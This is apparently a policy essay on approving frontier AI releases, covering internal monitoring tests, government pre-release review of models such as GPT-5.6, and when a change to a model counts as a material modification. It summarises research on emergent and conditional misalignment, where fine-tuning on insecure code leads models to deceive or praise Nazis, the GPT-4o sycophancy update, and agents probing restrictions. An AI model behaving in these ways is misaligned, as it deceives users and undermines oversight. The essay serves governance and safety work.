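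Limits on a model's access should hold even if the model ignores its instructions. Telling the model not to use the internet is much weaker than running it on a computer without a connection. The number of copies matters because 1,000 agents can try far more ways around a restriction than one can, and may produce more work than the staff can check.

Alder should test its monitoring before relying on it. It could have staff plant 60 rule-breaking actions among ordinary work and count how many the software catches. If the software catches all 60, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the share it misses. That bound applies only to violations like the planted ones, so Alder should use several kinds and keep adding new ones.

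If Alder makes the trigger for stopping work too sensitive, the model will hardly ever run. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Sol on internal coding tasks, about 1 task in 1,200 produced misaligned behaviour at severity level 3 or above. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day and stopped after every case would stop most days, and its staff would soon look for ways around the rule. Alder therefore stops for a confirmed breach, but not for every failed attempt. It should still count the attempts and send the approval back to the decider if they become more common.

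The head of safety should sign the approval and decide whether work can restart after a stop, rather than the leader of the research project. The approval might last 30 days and cover 50 named employees. If Alder then wanted to give the model to the whole company, it would have a month of real use to examine, including every alert and how staff responded.

An approval for a training run needs the same four parts, but the model will change while the approval is in force. Alder could set the tools and the maximum amount of computation, and require testers to examine a saved copy of the model after each quarter of the run. Training would pause if a copy became more capable than the environment was built to contain. Alder would choose that capability threshold before the run, when it has spent little money and can still change the plan cheaply.

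## Government review before release

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all keep the final decision on a release inside the company. A government that wants a part in it can have up to four powers:

- To test: officials get access to the model and run their own tests, but the developer may release it whatever they find.
- To advise: officials tell the developer what they think it should do, such as strengthening a filter, and the developer may ignore them.
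- To delay: the developer has to wait for a limited time and can then release the model.
- To refuse: the developer can't release the model without official consent.

A delay with no end date has the same effect as a refusal, so a power to delay a release needs a time limit. Even with a limit, this power falls short of a checkpoint, because officials can change only the release date. A government can also have more power in practice than its rules give it.

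| Arrangement | Power on paper | Power in practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 and the framework that followed in August | To test, if the developer agrees | At least to test |
| The US request about GPT-5.6 | To advise | To delay |
| The US task force led by Jay Clayton | To advise | To advise |
| China's filing scheme for public AI services | To require an assessment and a filing | To refuse |
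| MONITOR Act | To refuse | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | To test and to refuse | Not law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | To refuse dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified set of hacking tests and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together.

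The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. If a company gave a model to selected banks and hospitals on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access could start on August 2. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still follow the order. The order doesn't require the developer to wait for the results or act on them, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

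The law firm Pillsbury notes that the 30-day period drew particular attention because a draft from May reportedly called for a longer review. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the president reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

The classified tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might therefore stay below the threshold. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), noted that the order puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products, and warned that companies could come to feel they have to follow the voluntary process.

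### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went beyond testing and applied export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A later legal complaint by Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, alleges that the department gave a leading developer 90 minutes to comply with a directive that ended worldwide access to its best models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the controls but had to take the models offline. The company restored access after working with the government on the models' security.

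Two weeks later, as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On July 8 the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

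OpenAI called its participation voluntary. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company agreed because this seemed the best path to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI also objected to making the process a long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

A voluntary review becomes approval in practice when the company would not release the model without the government's agreement. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, changed its launch plan, let officials approve its customers, and held back the wide release until the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the president, treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The evidence for a threat is circumstantial,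 and OpenAI may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But the case does show that officials could delay a release without legal power to do so. It is unknown whether they could have blocked it, because they agreed to it.

The same process can give the government much less power over another model's release. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mentions no request to hold that model back. If Google was free to launch on its own schedule, the government could only test the model.

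OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its own Critical threshold for hacking, so officials were more cautious than the company's checkpoint required. They may have had good reasons, perhaps from classified tests. However, the government published no standard for the decision, and outsiders can't tell what new evidence, if any, persuaded officials between June 26 and July 8.

### The unpublished August framework

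The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

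Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the release but leaves less time to fix problems found in testing.

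Axios doesn't specify whether the access limits apply to the developer's employees, the government's, or both. If they apply to the developer's employees, a company that joins would have to restrict its own research use for up to a month. The review would then partly control internal deployment, and companies that use their best models to build the next ones would have a strong reason not to join.

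The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. The exclusion may have little practical effect if the most capable American models all stay closed, but it would matter a great deal if a developer published one.

Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. Having more viewpoints might improve the review, but a developer that disagreed with the outcome might not know whose decision to challenge.

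On September 1, Protect Democracy sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce a freedom-of-information request. The request sought information about the framework, the legal authority for it and the companies taking part, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group also wants the rules on access to models and the contracts with developers, according to TechRadar, and an injunction against withholding unclassified records. The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. Even if Protect Democracy wins completely, the threshold and the test results could remain hidden. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

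### The federal task force

In October 2026, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on advanced AI called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. It does not appear to have recommended whether the government should approve releases.

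The task force has instead agreed with six companies on dates for work on their own controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor safety by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. The commitments could improve the evidence a company has at its own checkpoint, but they don't give the government a say in any particular release.

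### China's mandatory scheme

China already requires review before many AI services reach the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This filing works much like a licence, because officials examine the application and can test the model, and the provider needs to complete the process before a public launch.

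A 2024 technical standard requires the provider to test the model with at least 300 questions from a bank of those it should refuse and at least 300 from a bank of those it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The standard mostly covers content, including political content that the authorities prohibit, so a high score doesn't show that the model is bad at hacking or that it would stay under its developer's control.

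China's regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, including 238 that year (about two every three days), and 346 by the end of March 2025. China has shown that a government can run mandatory review for hundreds of services, but at this rate the regulator can hardly give each one the weeks of adversarial testing by experts that OpenAI arranged for Astra. Many of the services are also far less capable than a frontier model. The measures exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing.

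### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, three serious bills would give the US government explicit power over the release of AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

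The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, goes furthest in changing the default by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Hashim and colleagues see this requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would test the models and give officials the evidence for their decisions.

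The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Testing before internal deployment would cover the months of internal use that a release review misses. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight.

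Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Officials could still block a dangerous model, but developers would have less idea beforehand of what would lead to a block. Like MONITOR, the bill relies on independent verifiers. Under the original July version, the Commerce Department would license those verifiers, and a company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

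Timing is a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about five months of 2026, so several generations of models could be released before then.

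### The case for a public decider

One argument for government review is that a public official, unlike a company's chief executive, usually has no financial stake in the launch. This argument has gained support since the incidents of summer 2026. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for mandatory independent audits and for standards set and enforced by the government. It argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

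Government reviewers' independence has limits, though. The June order gives the government early access to the models it reviews, and the NSA might want a model with strong hacking abilities for its own work. A reviewer who wants to use a model has a conflict of interest, even with no financial stake in the developer.

Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for government review. Suppose a release would bring its developer $1 billion and its customers another $1 billion, but has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 billion, which exceeds the total benefit of $2 billion. But even under full legal liability, a developer worth $50 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion and it would still make money on average by releasing the model. For smaller accidents that a company could afford, liability might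 work well enough without a government veto.

### Expertise, capacity and delay

Developers often understand their models much better than any official does, which is a common objection to government review. Officials can decide whether to approve a release without building the model or running every test, but they need to be able to recognise a weak case and ask for what is missing. They may also have information that the company lacks, such as intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to do or results from a competitor's model.

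Government reviewers need enough staff. In comments on a proposed governance framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, wrote that a release gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggested that, with roughly five frontier labs, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. If each of those five companies submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, the agency would have 600 review-days a year, or an average of 1.6 reviews at a time. That seems manageable on average, but companies often launch close together, and an agency that could handle only two reviews at a time would start to fall behind whenever three models arrived in the same week.

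Delay also has drawbacks. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, and during that time attackers could go on using older tools while most defenders had no access to the new one. A short legal deadline would limit this harm, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Allowing the release would let dangerous models through when the agency is understaffed, while making the developer keep waiting would let officials refuse a model without ever giving a reason. One compromise would hold the model back but require the agency to explain each extension in writing, with a fast route for security fixes and a right of appeal to a court.

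OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Its objection in June 2026 was to one kind of access process, so the two positions may be compatible. A company could reasonably accept a licence with published rules and still dislike having officials approve its customers one by one.

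### Secrecy and political favour

The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to get the desired score, and attackers would learn what officials worry about. But these risks don't require the procedure to be secret, so the government could keep the tests classified and still publish who decides, the deadline, the possible outcomes and how to appeal. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it "baffling" that the government withheld the whole framework.

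The most serious objection is that an official who can refuse a model for safety reasons might use that power for political favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving the Republican Party but not the Democratic Party early access before an election, or blocking one company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. It also fears secret demands about what a model may say. These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration has been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, and China's scheme already makes political content a condition of approval.

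Even so, the Center doesn't want to leave the decision entirely to companies. It accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly congressional override. A law could also allow refusals only for a short list of severe harms and require written reasons that a judge with security clearance could read.

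Courts would still be slow compared with a launch schedule, and a company that expects to need approval again next year may not want to sue the people who grant it. Regularly publishing every decision would help, since journalists and rival developers could compare how long each company waited and what conditions it received. The power could also be abused if it stayed informal. Anthropic had to take its models offline and OpenAI delayed a launch under arrangements that Congress never voted on, and neither company could point to a published rule when it disagreed.

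## What counts as a material modification

Every company or government approval covers a particular model with particular safeguards, users and limits, most of which will change within months. If every change needed a new approval, reviewers would have to meet even for minor changes such as a spelling correction, but without any new approvals a developer could end up selling a product that nobody had reviewed.

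A change is material if it could invalidate the reasons for the last approval, so materiality depends on those reasons as well as on the size of the change. For example, giving a model internet access is material if the reviewers approved the model because it had none.

### What can change

The examples below use Alder, the imaginary developer. Its approval covers one version of its flaw-finding model, with the standard filter and no internet access, for vetted businesses that check their own software.

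| What changes | A change that matters | A change that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alder trains the model further on thousands of working exploits | Alder saves the same weights in a different file format |
| System instructions (standing text that precedes every conversation) | Alder deletes the instruction to ask before running code | Alder corrects the spelling of a customer's name |
| Tools and memory | The model gets internet access | The model gets a calculator |
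| Computation per answer | The model may work on a task for two days instead of one hour | The model may spend 12 seconds on a summary instead of 10 |
| Safeguards | The filter stops checking requests in Russian | The filter runs on faster chips and reaches the same verdicts |
| Users | Anyone with an email address can open a free trial | Three more vetted businesses sign up |
| Purpose | A customer uses the model to decide which programmers to dismiss | A customer checks its phone app as well as its website |

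Only the first row involves the model's weights, but the other changes can be just as important. The tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a longer time limit or a higher level of access can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Moving a customer to a higher level of access may therefore change the risk more than months of retraining.

Memory is harder to handle because it can change a system without anyone deciding to change it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes agents whose stored memories gradually change their behavior, and agents that find ways to use their tools that the provider did not anticipate. In these cases, there is no update for a reviewer to examine. The approval could limit what the agent may remember, or require a test after a set amount of use.

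### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the legal provider of the modified model, with its own duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

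Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers). The one-third threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. If a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) with 10²² operations, that is a thousandth of the threshold.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the developer's training computation because training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. A fine-tune usually leaves the size unchanged, so the rule depends on whether the customer trained on more than a third as much data as the developer. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the threshold would be 5 trillion. The customer's fine-tune would use about 5 billion, equivalent to tens of thousands of books.

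A customer who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fallback threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In the example, a customer without the figure would have a threshold one-third as high.

The rule is easy to apply because a customer can do the calculation before training starts, and two people who do it should get the same answer. But the rule doesn't cover changes to tools, filters, instructions or users, because they involve no training. It also excludes the developer's own updates, which the European Commission counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present, and its *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

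These guidelines are not binding, and they mainly determine who has to document a modified model and who is responsible for it. They were a reasonable way to spare small companies from a large developer's duties. But the rule would be seriously flawed as a test for a company's own checkpoints, because very little training can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to that training.

### How little training it takes

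In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers chose because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The original study also included two control groups of models, one trained on secure code and the other on the same flawed code but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard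 questions, so fine-tuning alone did not seem to cause the misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 examples and 43 training steps. Suppose each example was 1,000 tokens long and the model had 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is one estimate for GPT-4o. Using the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the training would have taken 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5.4 × 10⁶), or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is about 1,500 times less than the customer's fine-tune in the earlier example, and about 1.5 million times below the one-third line.

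The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where the rate of misaligned answers on a test of deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. It was much less consistent in open models. Only two of twelve became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the problem comes from training for too long after a model has learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

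The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. In GPT-4o, reducing it to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Changing the learning rate doesn't in itself change the amount of computation, so two fine-tunes could use the same amount and produce models that behave very differently.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found the effect in four families of large models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, while a version trained on secure code scored 93.6. But two Qwen models lost about 5 and 11 points after training on secure code, so even harmless data may have some effect. None of the models trained on insecure code did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, so a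 developer that checked only whether its model was still capable would have missed the problem.

Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples, but diluting the bad examples may only hide their effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When the researchers added a system instruction to format each answer as Python code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Adding a seemingly trivial formatting instruction can therefore be a material modification if the instruction resembles something in the model's training.

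### Departure from an assessed design

The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

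These rules do not apply in practice yet. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). The agreement still needed formal adoption in June.

Unlike a computation threshold, this definition covers changes of purpose that involve no training. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the model hasn't changed. A retailer that starts using its applicant-screening system to decide on promotions has also probably made a substantial modification, especially if it adds performance reviews and video analysis that nobody assessed.

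Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might lower the score applicants need to be shortlisted, or retrain the system on the past year's applications. Either change could affect some groups of applicants more than others, and the Act sets no numerical limit for such effects. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a fine-tune that cut a model's rate of recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Such a measurement is useful evidence, but someone still has to make a legal judgement about the change.

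Planned changes can also cause harm. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. The alarms may then work worse because the scores they rely on now mean something slightly different, even though neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification.

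The exemption for planned changes gives providers a reason to list as many as possible in the first assessment. This is fine if they also test those changes, but a vague plan for "regular improvements" should not exempt an update that nobody has examined.

General-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to compare a modification with, which is a more basic problem. A company could address this by treating its own approval file as the assessed design. Any departure from the uses, safeguards and conditions in the file would then need review.

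### Effect on risk

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) ties review more directly to risk. A developer carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if certain later developments require it to update its report on the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this applies "ahead of a significant update".

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies the requirement by updating a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

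Of the legal and company tests, this one is closest to the definition of a material modification because it refers back to the reasons for accepting the risk. It can cover any row of the table, including a change of users. It can also cover an incident that reveals an old flaw in an unchanged model.

OpenAI's version commits the company to updating the report after it completes a risk assessment, but does not require it to hold back the changed model for either. It also covers only very severe risks. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering would probably not have counted as a material modification, although OpenAI had to withdraw it. A company's own checkpoints should therefore cover every harm that mattered to the original approval.

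### California's undefined standard

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial enough to require a new report, so each company largely sets its own test.

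A loose standard has some merit because lawmakers can't predict every way a model might change, and developers would be tempted to stay just below a precise threshold. But it gives little guidance to a company with a release due next week, which has an incentive to decide that only a model with a new name counts. OpenAI's framework is also meant to satisfy SB 53, but it applies the "materially undermined" trigger to models covered by the EU AI Act and does not appear to offer a separate test for California.

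*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's first choices in applying SB 53 will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. California could ask developers to publish a few examples of changes that would and would not need a report. Outsiders could then compare companies, and the law would not have to set a single threshold.

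### Four hard cases

The tests give different answers when the change is small, leaves the weights alone or comes from a customer.

| Change | One-third rule | EU "substantial modification" | Effect on risk | SB 53's "substantially modified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small updates by the developer | Does not apply | Possibly, if the system is high-risk | Yes, if the total effect is large | Unclear |
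| A new tool for an unchanged model | No | Only if the system is or becomes high-risk | Yes, if the tool adds enough risk | Probably not, since the model is the same |
| A weaker filter | No | Only if the system is high-risk | Yes, if the approval relied on the filter | Unclear |
| A customer's fine-tune | Almost never | Only if the system is or becomes high-risk | Yes, if someone measures the effect | Unclear |

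**Small changes can add up.** Suppose Alder's model helps with an attack in 5% of test requests when Alder approves it, and each of ten updates raises the rate by one percentage point. If Alder tests each version on 300 requests, it can't reliably distinguish a one-point rise from chance, so every update could pass a comparison with the previous version. If Alder compared the tenth update with the approved version, it would see a rise from 5% to 15%, about four times the standard error (a measure of how much the difference varies by chance).

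Alder should therefore compare every update with the approved version, and keep that baseline until a new approval replaces it. If it compares each update only with the version before it, the standard will slip a little each time.

If Alder gives its model a web browser, the one-third rule is not triggered because Alder has done no training. Adding the browser is clearly material under a risk test because it removes a limit that the approval relied on. It is less clear who is responsible when a customer connects a general-purpose agent to its own systems. CERRE points out that such an agent might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, even though no one chose that purpose. A developer could reduce this problem by listing the kinds of tools its approval covers and blocking the others by default.

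**A weaker filter.** Relaxing the filter is a material change, even if Alder has a good reason, such as the filter blocking too many legitimate requests, and even if nobody has misused the model. Alder approved the release partly because attackers failed to get past the old filter, and that evidence doesn't apply to the new one. OpenAI's examples don't include weaker safeguards, although its general wording covers them. A company's list of triggers should include them explicitly, because staff may see changing a filter setting as routine maintenance.

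A customer might fine-tune a model on its own old code without knowing that much of it is insecure. Under the Commission's guidelines, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. The original developer may still control them if the customer works through the developer's online service, but may never hear about the fine-tune if the customer has downloaded the weights.

In the online case, the developer can automatically test every fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. The customer also needs to help, because it knows what is in its data and where it plans to use the model. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass a test with only standard questions but misbehave whenever the customer's own software calls it. With downloaded weights, only the customer can run the test, so it needs its own checkpoint.

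### Using a small test to decide

A risk-based standard is circular, because Alder needs to know the effect of a change to decide whether to review it, but would learn the effect from the review. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to judge a modified model. One is to measure how its abilities or individual answers have changed. The other is to use indirect signs, such as the computation and data that went into the change. Indirect signs take little effort to check, but the emergent misalignment experiments show that they can be badly misleading.

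Under the Code, a developer can run a small test once a change has happened, without first knowing whether the change is material. Developers run these "lighter-touch" tests, which may be fully automated, at trigger points they set in advance. The triggers could depend on time, training computation, the stage of development, who has access, computation per answer, or what the model can reach and do. If the results are worrying, the developer makes a deeper assessment or starts the full process.

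OpenAI makes a weaker commitment. It "may from time to time" run such tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. The second condition brings back the circular problem, because OpenAI would often need the small test to find that reason. A firmer rule would require the test for every change to the weights, system instructions, tools, computation limits or safeguards, except for a short list of changes such as spelling corrections.

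A useful small test would run the same requests on the approved version and the changed one. It should cover several kinds of behaviour, because an overall score can hide an important change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous weapons, across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. For a medical adviser, a rise in false statements might matter most, while Alder would worry more about dangerous help.

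The rarer the problem, the more answers Alder needs to sample. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer, since 1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 benign examples, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, even with the coding instruction. Alder would need about 730 answers, all produced with that instruction, for the same chance of finding one.

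Even an imperfect test can save a lot of work. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 changes are material, and the small test flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 material changes and 98 harmless ones, so Alder would do 116 full reviews instead of 1,000. It would miss two material changes, which could be unacceptable if they made the model much more dangerous.

For this reason, some changes should go straight to a full review whatever the small test finds. Alder might list new internet access, removal of a safeguard, a new class of users and publication of the weights. It could also use the one-third rule to add very large training runs, as long as it never treats a smaller run as proof that a change is harmless.

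Developers may eventually be able to screen some fine-tunes before they begin. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If the method proves reliable, a developer could use it to choose which questions to test first. The developer would still need to test the finished model, because the prediction could be wrong.

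## What a modification review should require

When a change looks material, reviewers have to determine whether the last approval still covers the changed model. Suppose Alder wants to replace version 4.2 of its flaw-finding model with version 4.3, which it has trained further on customers' ratings of earlier answers. The review can be shorter if reviewers start from the existing approval file and look for what the change might have undone, because starting a new file would repeat a lot of work on matters the change doesn't affect.

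### The steps of the review

The team first describes what it changed, why, and what else will change in the same release. "Quality improvements" is too vague for a reviewer to know what to test. Alder might write that version 4.3 was trained on 80,000 customer ratings, that this training rewards answers customers like, and that the release also shortens the system instructions.

The reviewer then marks every reason for approval that the change could affect. Alder approved version 4.2 because of its capability tests, its filter's resistance to attack, and its identity checks on customers. New weights could affect the first two. The identity checks haven't changed, so nobody has to examine them again. If the reviewer can't tell whether a reason still holds, they mark it too.

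Next, Alder reruns the tests behind every reason on the list, along with a broad sample of tests of behaviour it doesn't expect to change. The experiments with insecure code showed that training on one subject can alter a model's answers on others, so the team can't safely rely on its own prediction of what will change. Broad testing can produce false alarms, though. If Alder runs 40 extra tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will produce two on average. Alder can repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new questions, before deciding that anything is wrong.

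Alder compares the results with those of the approved version, using the same questions, tools and time limits for both. It should decide beforehand how much worse a result can get before the release stops.

If version 4.3 passes, Alder releases it in stages, perhaps to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. If Alder receives a million requests a day, the first stage covers 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once within three days, although someone still has to notice it. Each stage needs a minimum length and a result that would stop the release.

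Throughout the release, Alder keeps version 4.2 ready to restore, along with that version's instructions and filter. Restoring only the old weights would create an untested combination.

The decider can extend the approval to version 4.3, add conditions, reject the update or ask for a full new approval. The record should also state whether version 4.3 becomes the new baseline. If it doesn't, the next update still has to match version 4.2.

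### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI followed several of these steps in April 2025 and still released an update that it had to withdraw within days. The new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision.

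The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

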